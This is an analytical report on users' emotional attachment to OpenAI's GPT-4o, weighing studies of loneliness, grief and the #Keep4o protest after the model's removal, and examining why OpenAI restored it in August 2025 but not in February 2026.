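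These results probably overstate how emotional the average user's conversations were, because everyone in the two groups used voice. In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as written ones. But the results predate the warmer version of March 2025 and the expanded memory of April 2025, so they may understate how attached people later became.

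The second part of the research was a 28-day trial using GPT-4o. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to the model for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

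On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Heavy users were lonelier and scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use. At equal amounts of use, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries simplified this result when they wrote that voice made no difference.

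Because participants chose how long to talk, the trial can't show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of -0.217 between time spent with ChatGPT and the change in how much people socialized. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so time spent accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that change. People who had socialized less to begin with also used ChatGPT slightly more.

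The trial also involved very little of the use people describe when they talk about losing a companion. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. After the first week, the mean score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers advised against generalizing from their results.

### Converting 0.15% into people

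In October 2025, two months after first removing GPT-4o, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The number of people this represents depends on ChatGPT's total weekly users. There were about 700 million when GPT-5 launched, and Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives a later figure of 900 million, so the October total was probably between the two.

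| Weekly users | Calculation | People showing signs of heightened attachment |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 700,000,000 × 0.0015 | 1,050,000 |
| 900 million | 900,000,000 × 0.0015 | 1,350,000 |

A tiny share of ChatGPT's users is thus more people than live in many cities. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Headlines about "over 1 million" users, such as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), refer to that estimate. The two groups can overlap but are not the same.

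OpenAI's estimate covers attachment to ChatGPT as a whole and is not broken down by model. By October, free users had been without GPT-4o for more than two months, so some of the million or so people may have been attached to GPT-5, or to a character they felt had survived the change. The weekly figure also leaves out people who were just as attached but did not show it in that week's conversations.

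OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who was fond of GPT-4o but had a full social life might not count. By comparison, *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for things like relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. That is 180 times OpenAI's share, but the poll covers a different population and a much broader kind of use.

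Detection errors matter a great deal when counting something so rare. OpenAI acknowledged that a system that catches a useful number of real cases will also raise some false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 in every million users have a worrying attachment, and that a detector finds 800 of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 999,000, or about 700 people. It would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, but nearly half would be false alarms, and it would miss 200 real cases. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate and warned that the figures might change materially as its methods improved.

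OpenAI's estimate is still the best available for ChatGPT as a whole, because it starts from all users rather than from those who complained. It suggests that very roughly a million people a week show possible signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The number attached to GPT-4o in particular is unknown. OpenAI later said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that figure also includes people who used the model only for work or liked its style.

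Dependence for work is even harder to count. Most people use ChatGPT for practical purposes. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1.1 million conversations in which only 1.9% of messages involved relationships or personal reflection. But using ChatGPT for work doesn't mean having built that work around GPT-4o. Someone who has spent a year carefully tuning prompts can't switch models as quickly as someone who asks for help with emails.

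### Japanese and English reactions to the loss

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito (2025), then an independent researcher, compared Japanese and English posts about GPT-4o from the first days after its removal. He collected 150 public posts on 8 and 9 August, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, by searching for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o". More than 90% came from X and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. He removed spam, duplicates and seemingly machine-written posts, then sorted the others into six categories, including emotional dependence or attachment.

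A post counted as attachment if it described the model as something like a person, such as a trusted partner or an only friend, or expressed an emotional response to losing its personality. Technical complaints and passing jokes did not count. Naito coded every post himself, had GPT-5's reasoning model code them independently, and made the final decision when the two disagreed.

| Language | Attachment | All other posts | Share expressing attachment |
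|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 58 | 16 | 78.4% |
| English | 29 | 47 | 38.2% |

Users expressed attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of 76 English posts (38%), an odds ratio of 5.88 (95% confidence interval 2.86 to 12.09). A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance between two random samples. One Japanese user wrote of having cried all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. The English posts included more insults, criticism of the company and jokes.

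Naito attributes the gap to culture, drawing on a well-known psychological theory that people in East Asia tend to see themselves through their relationships, while people in the West tend to see themselves as independent individuals. The study doesn't test this explanation. It has no information about the writers except their language, and Japanese users might also have differed from English-speaking ones in how they used ChatGPT or in which of them posted on X.

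The coding is less reliable than Naito reports. He gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, a measure of how far two coders agree beyond chance. But he also reports 27 disagreements in 150 posts, so the coders agreed on 82% of posts before any correction for chance, and kappa must be lower than that. Calculated from his published category totals, it is about 0.70, which is respectable but not as strong. He also assigned ambiguous posts to the category with the stronger emotional tone. Because disputes about tone were more common in Japanese, this rule probably widened the gap.

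But it is unlikely to have created the gap. Even if all 27 disputed posts were Japanese and he had wrongly counted them all as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to 31 out of 74, or 42%, still slightly above the English share. Some of the disputes, though, concerned English sarcasm and memes.

The greater problem is how Naito found the posts. People who search for a hashtag or write about "4o" within two days of losing it are more likely than others to care about it, so his figures do not show that 78% of Japanese users were attached to GPT-4o. He also chose the first 48 hours to record reactions before the system changed, but Altman promised on 8 August to restore the model, and some subscribers could select it again on the 9th. The study gives good evidence that the public reaction differed between the two languages, but almost none about how common attachment was in either.

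### Grief at Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

People had grieved for chatbots before. In February 2023, the company behind Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, and Boles reports that some of them felt romantically rejected. Lai cites a case study in which users said the change was equivalent to their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

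Replika's users could still open the app and talk to a companion with the same name, but they were grieving because the companion no longer behaved like the one they knew. People who opened an old GPT-4o conversation in August 2025 and got a reply from GPT-5 were in a similar position.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed entirely. In a study that Lai and Wu both discuss, Jaime Banks found that users described the closure as a deletion, a departure or a death. Their response depended on what they thought their companion was. Some saw it as an idea or a set of data that they could move, and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought it belonged to the app itself, and mourned it as someone who had died.

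GPT-4o's users divided in much the same way. Before the second removal, Rae saved her last exchanges with Barry and moved to a platform she had created herself. She said the new version felt different, like someone returning from a long trip (Eastern Eye). But another user, quoted by Lai, wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," so for that person a copy of the old conversations could not have replaced the model.

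According to Sixth Tone, a user in China known as SkeweredKebab held a funeral for her GPT-4o "husband" on the day of the second removal. She had wanted to cancel her subscription, but she subscribed to GPT-5.2 instead. She said GPT-4o had asked her to think of the new model as their child.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the Replika and GPT-5 episodes in a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Boles, they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change.

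| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Loss-related posts that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common in both communities. The reaction was stronger among Replika's users, as one would expect of an app built for intimate relationships. It is more surprising that users of a general-purpose assistant reacted similarly, with some describing their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else".

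GPT-5 also launched with a broken router and tight usage limits, which annoyed people with no attachment to GPT-4o, so the increase in negative posts about ChatGPT does not measure grief. The posts that mention mental health are more worrying, but they don't show how many people were affected. Someone who used the word "depressed" might have meant that the removal caused their depression, or that GPT-4o had helped with an earlier one. De Freitas acknowledged that the study captured language rather than clinical diagnoses, and that Reddit posters are not typical users.

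The loudest public posts overrepresent grieving users, but other users may have grieved the loss of GPT-4o without posting about it. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) reviews research on such losses and applies the term "disenfranchised grief", which means grief that other people don't accept as legitimate. Users who expect ridicule may play down their distress or keep it to themselves. They had reason to expect it, since The Guardian reported that outsiders mocked Reddit communities of people with AI partners in August 2025.

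The same paper describes the grief as comparable to bereavement. Individual accounts support this, but none of the studies above measured how long the grief over GPT-4o lasted or whether it disrupted people's lives as much as a death does. Clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson, interviewed in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), expected most healthy people to cope well. She thought others might experience something like the loss of a friend because they were losing a support system.

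### What users said they gained

Many users said GPT-4o helped them. One post in Lai's collection reads, "ChatGPT 4o saved me from anxiety and depression". The users who spoke to The Guardian said their companions had improved their lives. They also recognized that such relationships could become harmful, mainly when people forget they are dealing with technology.

Isolated people often valued a chatbot because it was available when nobody else was. The Boston Globe (2025) describes a woman named DiNello who lay in bed and dictated a message to ChatGPT saying she felt nobody wanted her anywhere. It replied kindly, suggested ways she could look after herself, made a few jokes and urged her to contact friends. She said it felt "like something magical came into my life."

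Some neurodivergent users described more practical help. Eastern Eye reported that Ursie Hart began using an AI companion while struggling with ADHD and found that it helped with her routines as well as giving emotional support. Her case is hard to classify as either instrumental dependency or relational attachment, because someone who relies on a companion's encouragement to get through the day's tasks loses that routine along with the companion.

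In *A neurodivergent perspective on healthy attachment to AI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes being diagnosed with autism and ADHD at 35, after a decade of getting worse. The diagnosis explained the past but gave the writer no tools for dealing with it. The writer's husband was loving but could not help either, and had grown tired of watching the struggle. The writer had started using ChatGPT around the time of the diagnosis, at first as a substitute for Google. Because a supportive partner had not been enough, the objection that people should turn to other people instead is weak in a case like this.

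Johnson thought a friendly chatbot could help socially excluded or neurodivergent people practice social skills or keep track of their thoughts, as they might in a journal. De Freitas likewise told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient. But he warned that it also leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

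Research partly supports these accounts. Wu cites interviews with 18 Replika users that found the relationships could be rewarding and improve how people felt about their lives. Phang and colleagues report that in the 2025 trial, participants who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot became less so with the engaging voice than with text. This result comes from one subgroup and may not replicate, but it is evidence that a warmer chatbot is not always worse for vulnerable people.

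Users' own reports can be unreliable because people who are unhealthily attached to a chatbot may misjudge its effect on them. Small trusted ChatGPT until her soulmate failed to appear for the second time, and a week earlier she might have told an interviewer that it was a great help. But dismissing every favorable report for this reason would mean that no evidence from users could count in the model's favor.

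### Worse off with GPT-4o, or without it?

Whether removing GPT-4o did more good than harm depends on how each user would have fared with and without it. People grieve even for relationships that were bad for them, so a user's grief after the removal doesn't show that losing the model harmed them. A user who was harmed while using it might still have been lonelier or in more danger with nobody to talk to.

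In 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Zhao and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to the right comparison. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became modestly less lonely than those who stopped for one (an apparently standardized coefficient of -0.10, p = 0.03), spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

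This provides the comparison without a chatbot that the 2025 trial lacked, and suggests the average user might gain a little from a break. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They had also agreed to a short pause and knew they would get their assistant back, whereas people who lost a companion in August 2025 had no such assurance.

Both trials were also far too small to show what happens to strongly attached users. If 0.15% of participants fell into OpenAI's category, Zhao and colleagues would have had about one such person (625 × 0.0015 = 0.9) and Fang and colleagues one or two (981 × 0.0015 = 1.5). The average over hundreds of people can improve while those one or two get much worse, or the reverse. Researchers would need to recruit such users deliberately, but randomly taking away something a vulnerable person relies on raises serious ethical problems.

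The collections of posts and the individual stories don't show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people either. Campaigners had a reason to describe how much it helped them, and lawsuits concern people for whom something went terribly wrong. Neither source gives the total number of people in a similar situation, which is needed to calculate a rate.

OpenAI was in a better position to find out. Its first removal of GPT-4o resembled an experiment, because free users lost the model permanently while subscribers got it back within days. If the company had surveyed heavy emotional users on both kinds of plan before the launch and again some months later, it could have compared how similarly attached people fared with and without the model. The comparison would have been imperfect, since subscribers differ from free users in other ways, and the free users who missed GPT-4o most could pay $20 a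 month to get it back.

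## How private loss became organised protest

In August 2025, many users who mourned GPT-4o also asked for it back, most visibly on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, and Wu studied 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The two studies show in detail how campaigners argued, but they provide little evidence of how many GPT-4o users agreed.

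### From grief to a complaint against OpenAI

Online communities gave some users people to grieve with. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, 16% of posts introduced a companion, often after the writer had spent a long time only reading. Another 12% of discussions concerned mutual support, and about a third of those presented the members as a group that deserved recognition. One member, imagining everyone gathered in one place, wrote, "We're a city's worth." Someone who feared ridicule for missing a chatbot could learn there that others missed theirs too. The study doesn't cover members' activity on X, so it can't show how many joined #Keep4o.

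On X, users wrote directly to the people who had made the decision. Lai's sample included 598 replies, and nearly half went to Sam Altman (231) or OpenAI (60), the two accounts best placed to reverse the removal. "This feels cruel, Sam," one user wrote. Another asked people not to hate GPT-5, because it was "not its fault that OpenAI is greedy".

Users may fight a loss harder when they blame a company for it and think the company could still undo it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyzed about 800 posts from five Reddit communities about the end of relationships with AI companions. Users who thought a company was holding back an otherwise intact companion, and that the change was reversible, kept trying to rescue it. Users who thought the companion was gone for good more often looked back on the relationship and accepted its end. GPT-4o's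 users had good reason to think their loss was reversible, because OpenAI still ran the model for developers.

The rescues in that study were mostly private repairs, such as loading old conversations into a new chatbot, rather than campaigns. The study's summary table also lists repeated repair attempts as a usual response to losses users considered permanent, which contradicts its text. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about Replika and GPT-5 in which users who wrote of the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its former state.

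### What the first posts said

Lai used X's official search interface to collect every public English post with the hashtag, then removed duplicates. Two researchers read all 1,482 posts, developed ten yes-or-no labels and applied them separately to every post. A post could have several labels or none.

By Lai's count, 402 posts (27%) expressed relational attachment, 192 (13%) expressed instrumental dependency, and 93 (6.3%) expressed both. Almost half of the posts about instrumental dependency also expressed attachment. But 871 posts (59%) received none of the ten labels, so most posts under the hashtag described no form of dependence.

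The 13% figure probably overstates how many posts concerned work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) had the productivity label. Most of the others in this group were labelled "personal relevance", which Lai defines as feeling more confident, validated and understood. That definition is closer to emotional support than to work.

The figure for attachment is uncertain too. Under relationships, the codebook includes "reverse tool perception", which means treating the model as more than a tool. This label alone covers 489 posts, so the total of 402 must leave it out. However, some counts also seem too high. Lai states that a label counts only if both researchers assigned it, but the published frequencies match the first researcher's labels alone. The agreement statistics imply that both assigned "personal relevance" to only about 40 posts, though 143 were reported. Applying the stated rule would lower the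 shares for both attachment and reliance for work, but attachment would still be much more common.

Naito searched for the model's name instead of the hashtag, so his study is a partial check on Lai's. He found attachment in 38% of English posts from 8 and 9 August. Lai's figure is lower, so it doesn't seem to have been inflated by a hashtag that attracted only grieving users. Naito classed 6 of 76 English posts and 1 of 74 Japanese posts as criticism of issues such as how the platform was run. He probably undercounted such criticism, because he resolved doubtful cases in favor of emotion. Even so, in the first two days people seem to have written more about losing the model than about whether OpenAI had the right to remove it.

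### Lost choice and demands for rights

Lai argues that grief and disrupted work became a collective protest because users felt OpenAI had taken away their choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, calling this a basic right. Another complained, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel."

Lai explains such complaints with psychological reactance, a theory the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. According to the theory, people who believe someone is restricting their freedom want to restore it. They may resist the restriction, look for a way around it or mobilize others. They tend to react more strongly when someone openly imposes a limit than when the same limit arises unintentionally.

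Reactance could affect even a subscriber who had rarely opened ChatGPT's model picker. On 6 August she could choose between GPT-4o, o3 and several other models, but two days later they were gone from the menu. She might have moved to GPT-5 willingly if they had stayed. Whatever she thought of GPT-5, she wanted the menu back because OpenAI had made the decision for her.

If this explanation is right, posts that complain of lost choice should demand rights more often than other posts. Lai tested this with three lists of words and phrases. The first was used to score each post from 0 to 3 for language about lost choice: 1 for a sudden change ("without warning"), 2 for an explicit loss of options ("can't choose") and 3 for coercion ("forced"). The second identified demands for rights, with words such as "democracy" and "consent", and the third identified grief and betrayal, with words such as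 "friend" and "soul".

Of the posts with any language about lost choice, 27.7% also demanded rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Dividing the first share by the second, before rounding, gives a risk ratio of 1.85, meaning that demands for rights were 85% more common in posts about lost choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 2.68. A ratio of 1 would mean that the demands were equally common in both groups. Because the interval excludes 1, chance alone is an unlikely explanation if each post counts as independent evidence.

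| Language about lost choice | Posts | Demanded rights | Expressed grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only a sudden change (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit loss of options (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercion (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The 31 posts that described the loss of choice as forced account for the whole difference. The published percentages imply that 83 posts mentioned lost choice in some way and that 23 of them demanded rights. Of those 23, 16 were among the 31 posts about coercion. Only 7 of the other 52 posts (13%) demanded rights, a slightly lower share than among posts that did not mention lost choice.

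Thirty-one posts are too few for a precise estimate. Even if each came from a different person, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Some may well share an author. Ten accounts wrote 28% of all the posts in the sample, and the busiest wrote 79, so a few people who often used the word "forced" could have produced much of the result. Lai calls the evidence for a threshold suggestive.

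The word lists were also crude. They caught only about 10% of the posts in which the two researchers, who had judged every post themselves, found lost choice. The researchers' judgments imply that roughly 670 posts, or 45% of the sample, mentioned lost choice, and about 600 of these were in the comparison group. The lists may also have created part of the link, because "removed without consent" counts as coercion and "consent" counts as a demand for rights, so one phrase could put a post in both categories. The researchers had also judged every post for demands for rights, so comparing their two sets of judgments would have been a better test.

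Lai concludes that language about lost choice was associated with demands for rights but not with grief. The second half of that claim is weak because the data are too sparse to show that the two associations differ. For posts with any language about lost choice, the risk ratio for grief and betrayal was 1.44, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.28. That interval includes 1, which would mean no association, but it also includes 1.85, the ratio for demands for rights.

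Reactance plausibly explains why users cared so much about the model menu, but it is a theory about motives, which the posts alone can't establish. A customer who has paid for a choice of models may object to losing it simply because the product has got worse. Someone trying to persuade a company in public may use "forced" and "rights" together because both are strong words.

### What the campaign asked for

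Wu followed the hashtag for much longer than Lai, through the second removal in February 2026 and the weeks after it. The study includes only original posts, not replies or reposts. Wu wrote the definitions and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, for the main coding. The model classified 57,419 posts as having enough text to interpret and assigned each one a main theme where possible. It also recorded up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o and any demands the writer made.

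The most common theme was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3%), followed by people's experiences with GPT-4o (14.9%). Posts about the campaign itself, including its petitions, made up 10.9%, and posts about users' rights and AI governance made up 9.7%. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Almost a quarter of posts fitted none of the eight themes.

About 40% of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model or objecting to its removal. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31% GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 25% wider social or ethical values. Only 11% mentioned personal help or a history of working together, and most of those also mentioned trust or a relationship. This agrees with Lai's finding that people who relied on GPT-4o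 for practical help were often also attached to it.

Nearly half of the posts, 27,560, contained at least one demand. A post could contain several, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond to users or accept responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse changes to how the model behaves | 20.8% |
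| Give users control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatizing users and their relationships with AI | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12.2% |
| Give fair notice and provide an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model long term, for instance by releasing its weights | 3.5% |
| Pay compensation or provide another specific remedy | 1.1% |

Although the campaign was named after keeping GPT-4o, 58% of the posts that made a demand did not ask for access to it. One likely reason is that subscribers could select the model for most of the period. They had new complaints by then. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the application could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had selected. A subscriber who chose GPT-4o could therefore get a reply from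 another model when she most wanted one from GPT-4o.

People who asked for access cited relationships and users' rights equally often, each in 24.7% of their posts. Among posts that argued from users' rights, 34% gave no other reason, the highest such share for any of the main reasons. Wu reports only totals for the whole period, so the study can't show whether individual users began with grief and later turned to rights.

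Wu has so far tested the reliability of the coding for reasons, but not for themes or demands. Five AI models and one human researcher coded the same 200 posts. For the six main reasons, Cohen's kappa between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personal help to 0.80 for the lack of an equivalent alternative. Agreement on users' rights was moderate, at 0.59. Wu also ran an extra check on categories where the model was more likely to make mistakes, which may have changed their size relative to the others. Different coding could easily remove the small gap between demands for accountability and demands for access, but it is much less likely to remove the many demands for things other than access.

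### How many people took part

The 61,846 posts in Wu's sample came from 6,270 accounts, an average of 9.9 each. OpenAI's October estimate implied that about a million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, roughly 160 for every account in the sample, although the two groups overlap only partly. The campaign was therefore small compared with the number of people who may have been attached to ChatGPT, and much smaller still compared with its total number of users.

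A minority of the accounts probably wrote most of the posts. In Lai's sample, 208 of the 381 accounts posted once, while the ten busiest together wrote 416 posts. Wu gives no such breakdown, so the percentage of posts expressing a view in that study could differ greatly from the percentage of people who held it. The posts in Wu's sample had about 58 million views, but this figure counts a person once for each post they saw, and campaigners presumably read one another's posts.

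Both studies cover one hashtag on one platform. Naito mentions another, #4oforever, and people also protested on Reddit and OpenAI's forum. A user who was happy with GPT-5, or who missed GPT-4o but accepted its removal, had little reason to write "#Keep4o". The percentages therefore describe the arguments of people who had mostly taken a side already, and can't be used to estimate what share of GPT-4o's users wanted it back.

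Even campaigners' public posts are an imperfect guide to their private feelings. Some may have exaggerated their grief to get Altman's attention. Others may have hidden it, because a complaint about consumer choice attracts less ridicule than one about losing a partner. Campaigners were probably aware of the ridicule, since Wu's sample contains many objections to stigma. Some may also have used a chatbot to help write their posts. Naito tried to remove machine-written text from his sample, but Lai and Wu report no such step.

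### Why users complained instead of leaving

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's new menu can eat elsewhere, while a parent whose local school is declining may complain to the head teacher because moving house is expensive.

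Some GPT-4o users could easily cancel their subscriptions and try a rival. One wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini," referring to Google's chatbot. But Lai argues that leaving was useless to people who believed their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. For the user who had lost Rui, for instance, leaving would have made the loss final, so the only remaining option was to persuade OpenAI to restore the model.

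Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and uses it to explain why so few posts describe moving to another service. Wu's figure of 2.3% for alternatives is weak evidence for this because it is a poor measure of how many people left. Each post had only one theme, so a post by someone who had tried a rival but mainly wanted to say that GPT-4o was better fell into a different category. People who had left quietly also had little reason to keep using #Keep4o, so posts with the hashtag are likely to undercount them.

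On Reddit, people wrote much more about saving their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that 22% of discussions about model updates and loss were about preserving a companion, for example by keeping logs, writing custom instructions or telling the new model the couple's story again. One member said a shared ritual had carried the relationship from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Another decided against moving but thought it "foolish not to have a plan B".

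Other research also suggests that many people think a companion can move to another model or platform. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 58 Soulmate users in Banks's study often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users often distinguished their companion from the model or platform that ran it. Only a small minority treated them as the same, and these users tended to accept the change instead of trying to reverse it, which is the opposite of what Lai's argument would predict.

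Even people who believed that only GPT-4o would do could leave ChatGPT if they had enough skill to use the model through the API, so Lai's claim that moving was not even conceivable is too strong.

When a whole service closes, as Soulmate did, its users have little to gain from complaining and may as well try to rebuild their companions elsewhere. OpenAI was still in business, still had GPT-4o's weights and could put the model back in the menu within days. Posting on X took little effort and had a real chance of working. Users' belief that OpenAI might listen may therefore explain the protest better than their inability to leave.

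Users could also combine voice with exit, for example by saving their conversations, looking for another service and posting under #Keep4o on the same evening. OpenAI could ignore a user who had no alternative and still collect her $20 a month. One member of the Reddit forum applied for a 13-hour shift to pay for getting a GPT-4o companion back. A threat to cancel put more pressure on the company, but Wu's totals for demands do not show how many people made such a threat, because they exclude posts that said only "No 4o, no subscription".

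## Why the first removal was reversed and the second held

In August 2025, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back about 26 hours after removing it. When it removed the model again in February 2026, it kept to its decision, even though the campaigners now had six months' experience. The company, the model and the chief executive were the same, but almost everything else had changed. Two cases are too few to separate all the possible causes, but they make some explanations much more plausible than others.

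### What pushed OpenAI to give way in August

Altman personally decided to bring GPT-4o back, according to an interview with The Verge excerpted by OODA Loop. He had little hard information at the time. TechRepublic reported that some subscribers said during the Reddit session that they were cancelling, but neither Altman nor Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave a number of cancellations when they discussed the episode the following week.

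The money at stake was probably modest. If a hypothetical 100,000 Plus subscribers had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, or 2% of what 5 million subscribers would pay at $20 each. Its API traffic doubled in 48 hours, and Altman said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. These figures could hide a loss of subscribers, because most ChatGPT users are on the free plan, but they don't suggest that OpenAI was in financial trouble.

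The backlash was damaging OpenAI's reputation. A Reddit post that called the GPT-5 launch "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described the reaction as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. GPT-5 was supposed to show that the company still led the field, but by the second day much of the public discussion was about what OpenAI had removed.

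OpenAI could also restore GPT-4o at little cost, because it was still running the model for developers and only had to reconnect it to ChatGPT's menu. Turley told Heath that removing it "definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that the aim was simplicity. Altman did say that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models, but a subscriber who sends a message to GPT-4o is usually not sending it to GPT-5, so the extra load was smaller than the total load from GPT-4o messages. OpenAI conceded less on GPT-4.5, an expensive model, which it restored only for the $200 plan even though Plus subscribers had lost it too.

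The promise also left OpenAI free to remove GPT-4o later, because Altman said the company would watch how much people used the model before deciding how long to keep it. He could end a week of bad publicity by running an old model for a few more months.

### Attachment or a bad launch?

Altman's post of 11 August, which Kellogg reproduces in full in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*, supports both explanations. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to its models for about a year. He thought heavy reliance on ChatGPT was fine if it helped people reach their own goals and made them more satisfied with their lives over the years, but bad if the chatbot steered them away from their longer-term well-being without their noticing, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. He described this as his current thinking, "not yet an official" company position.

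By that standard, some people should have gotten GPT-4o back and others perhaps should not. OpenAI restored the model to anyone who paid, whether it had helped or harmed them. The mistake Altman admitted in the post was suddenly removing models that people used in their workflows.

Three days later, at a dinner with reporters, Altman put more emphasis on users' attachment to GPT-4o. He said OpenAI had assumed that almost everyone would welcome a better model and had not considered the one-sided bonds that some users had formed with the old one. But he also said that people in such relationships were "a very small percentage" of users. When asked whether he had felt any grief himself, he answered, "I had not an ounce of that."

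If Altman was right about the percentage, the number of users attached to GPT-4o can't alone explain why he gave way so quickly. In August they were joined by users who would not normally have sided with them. The broken router had made GPT-5 look worse than it was, tight limits annoyed heavy users, and people with carefully built routines had lost eight models overnight. Goldman blamed the router for the backlash in her headline. Naito's sample also suggests that the backlash extended beyond attached users, since more than 60% of the English posts he collected in the first two days expressed no attachment.

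However, a bad launch doesn't explain why GPT-4o in particular came back. OpenAI repaired the router, doubled GPT-5's limits for Plus users and tested a cap of 3,000 reasoning requests a week. Those changes should have been enough if the launch faults had been the whole problem. Altman promised GPT-4o's return on the same day that he explained the router failure, so he evidently did not expect a working GPT-5 to satisfy users. He also restored GPT-4o before o3 and GPT-4.1, but that may be because it had been the default and so had many more users than either.

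Most likely, users asked for GPT-4o back because they were attached to it, and the bad launch made satisfying them more urgent for OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had restored the model for "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who needed more time to move creative work to a new model and who preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It mentioned neither grief nor the router. By then several families were suing the company over GPT-4o, so it had good reason to talk about creative work rather than companionship.

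### When choosing GPT-4o no longer guaranteed GPT-4o

The restoration soon became less complete. In late September 2025, some subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was switching sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article about the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes the substitute as a safety model. Turley publicly explained the switching as a safety measure.

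Unlike the router at GPT-5's launch, this software overrode the user's choice of model. For example, a woman might tell GPT-4o about an irritating day at work, then mention in her next message that it is the anniversary of her father's death. ChatGPT would classify the second message as sensitive and send it to another model, whose reply would appear in the same conversation but in an unfamiliar style.

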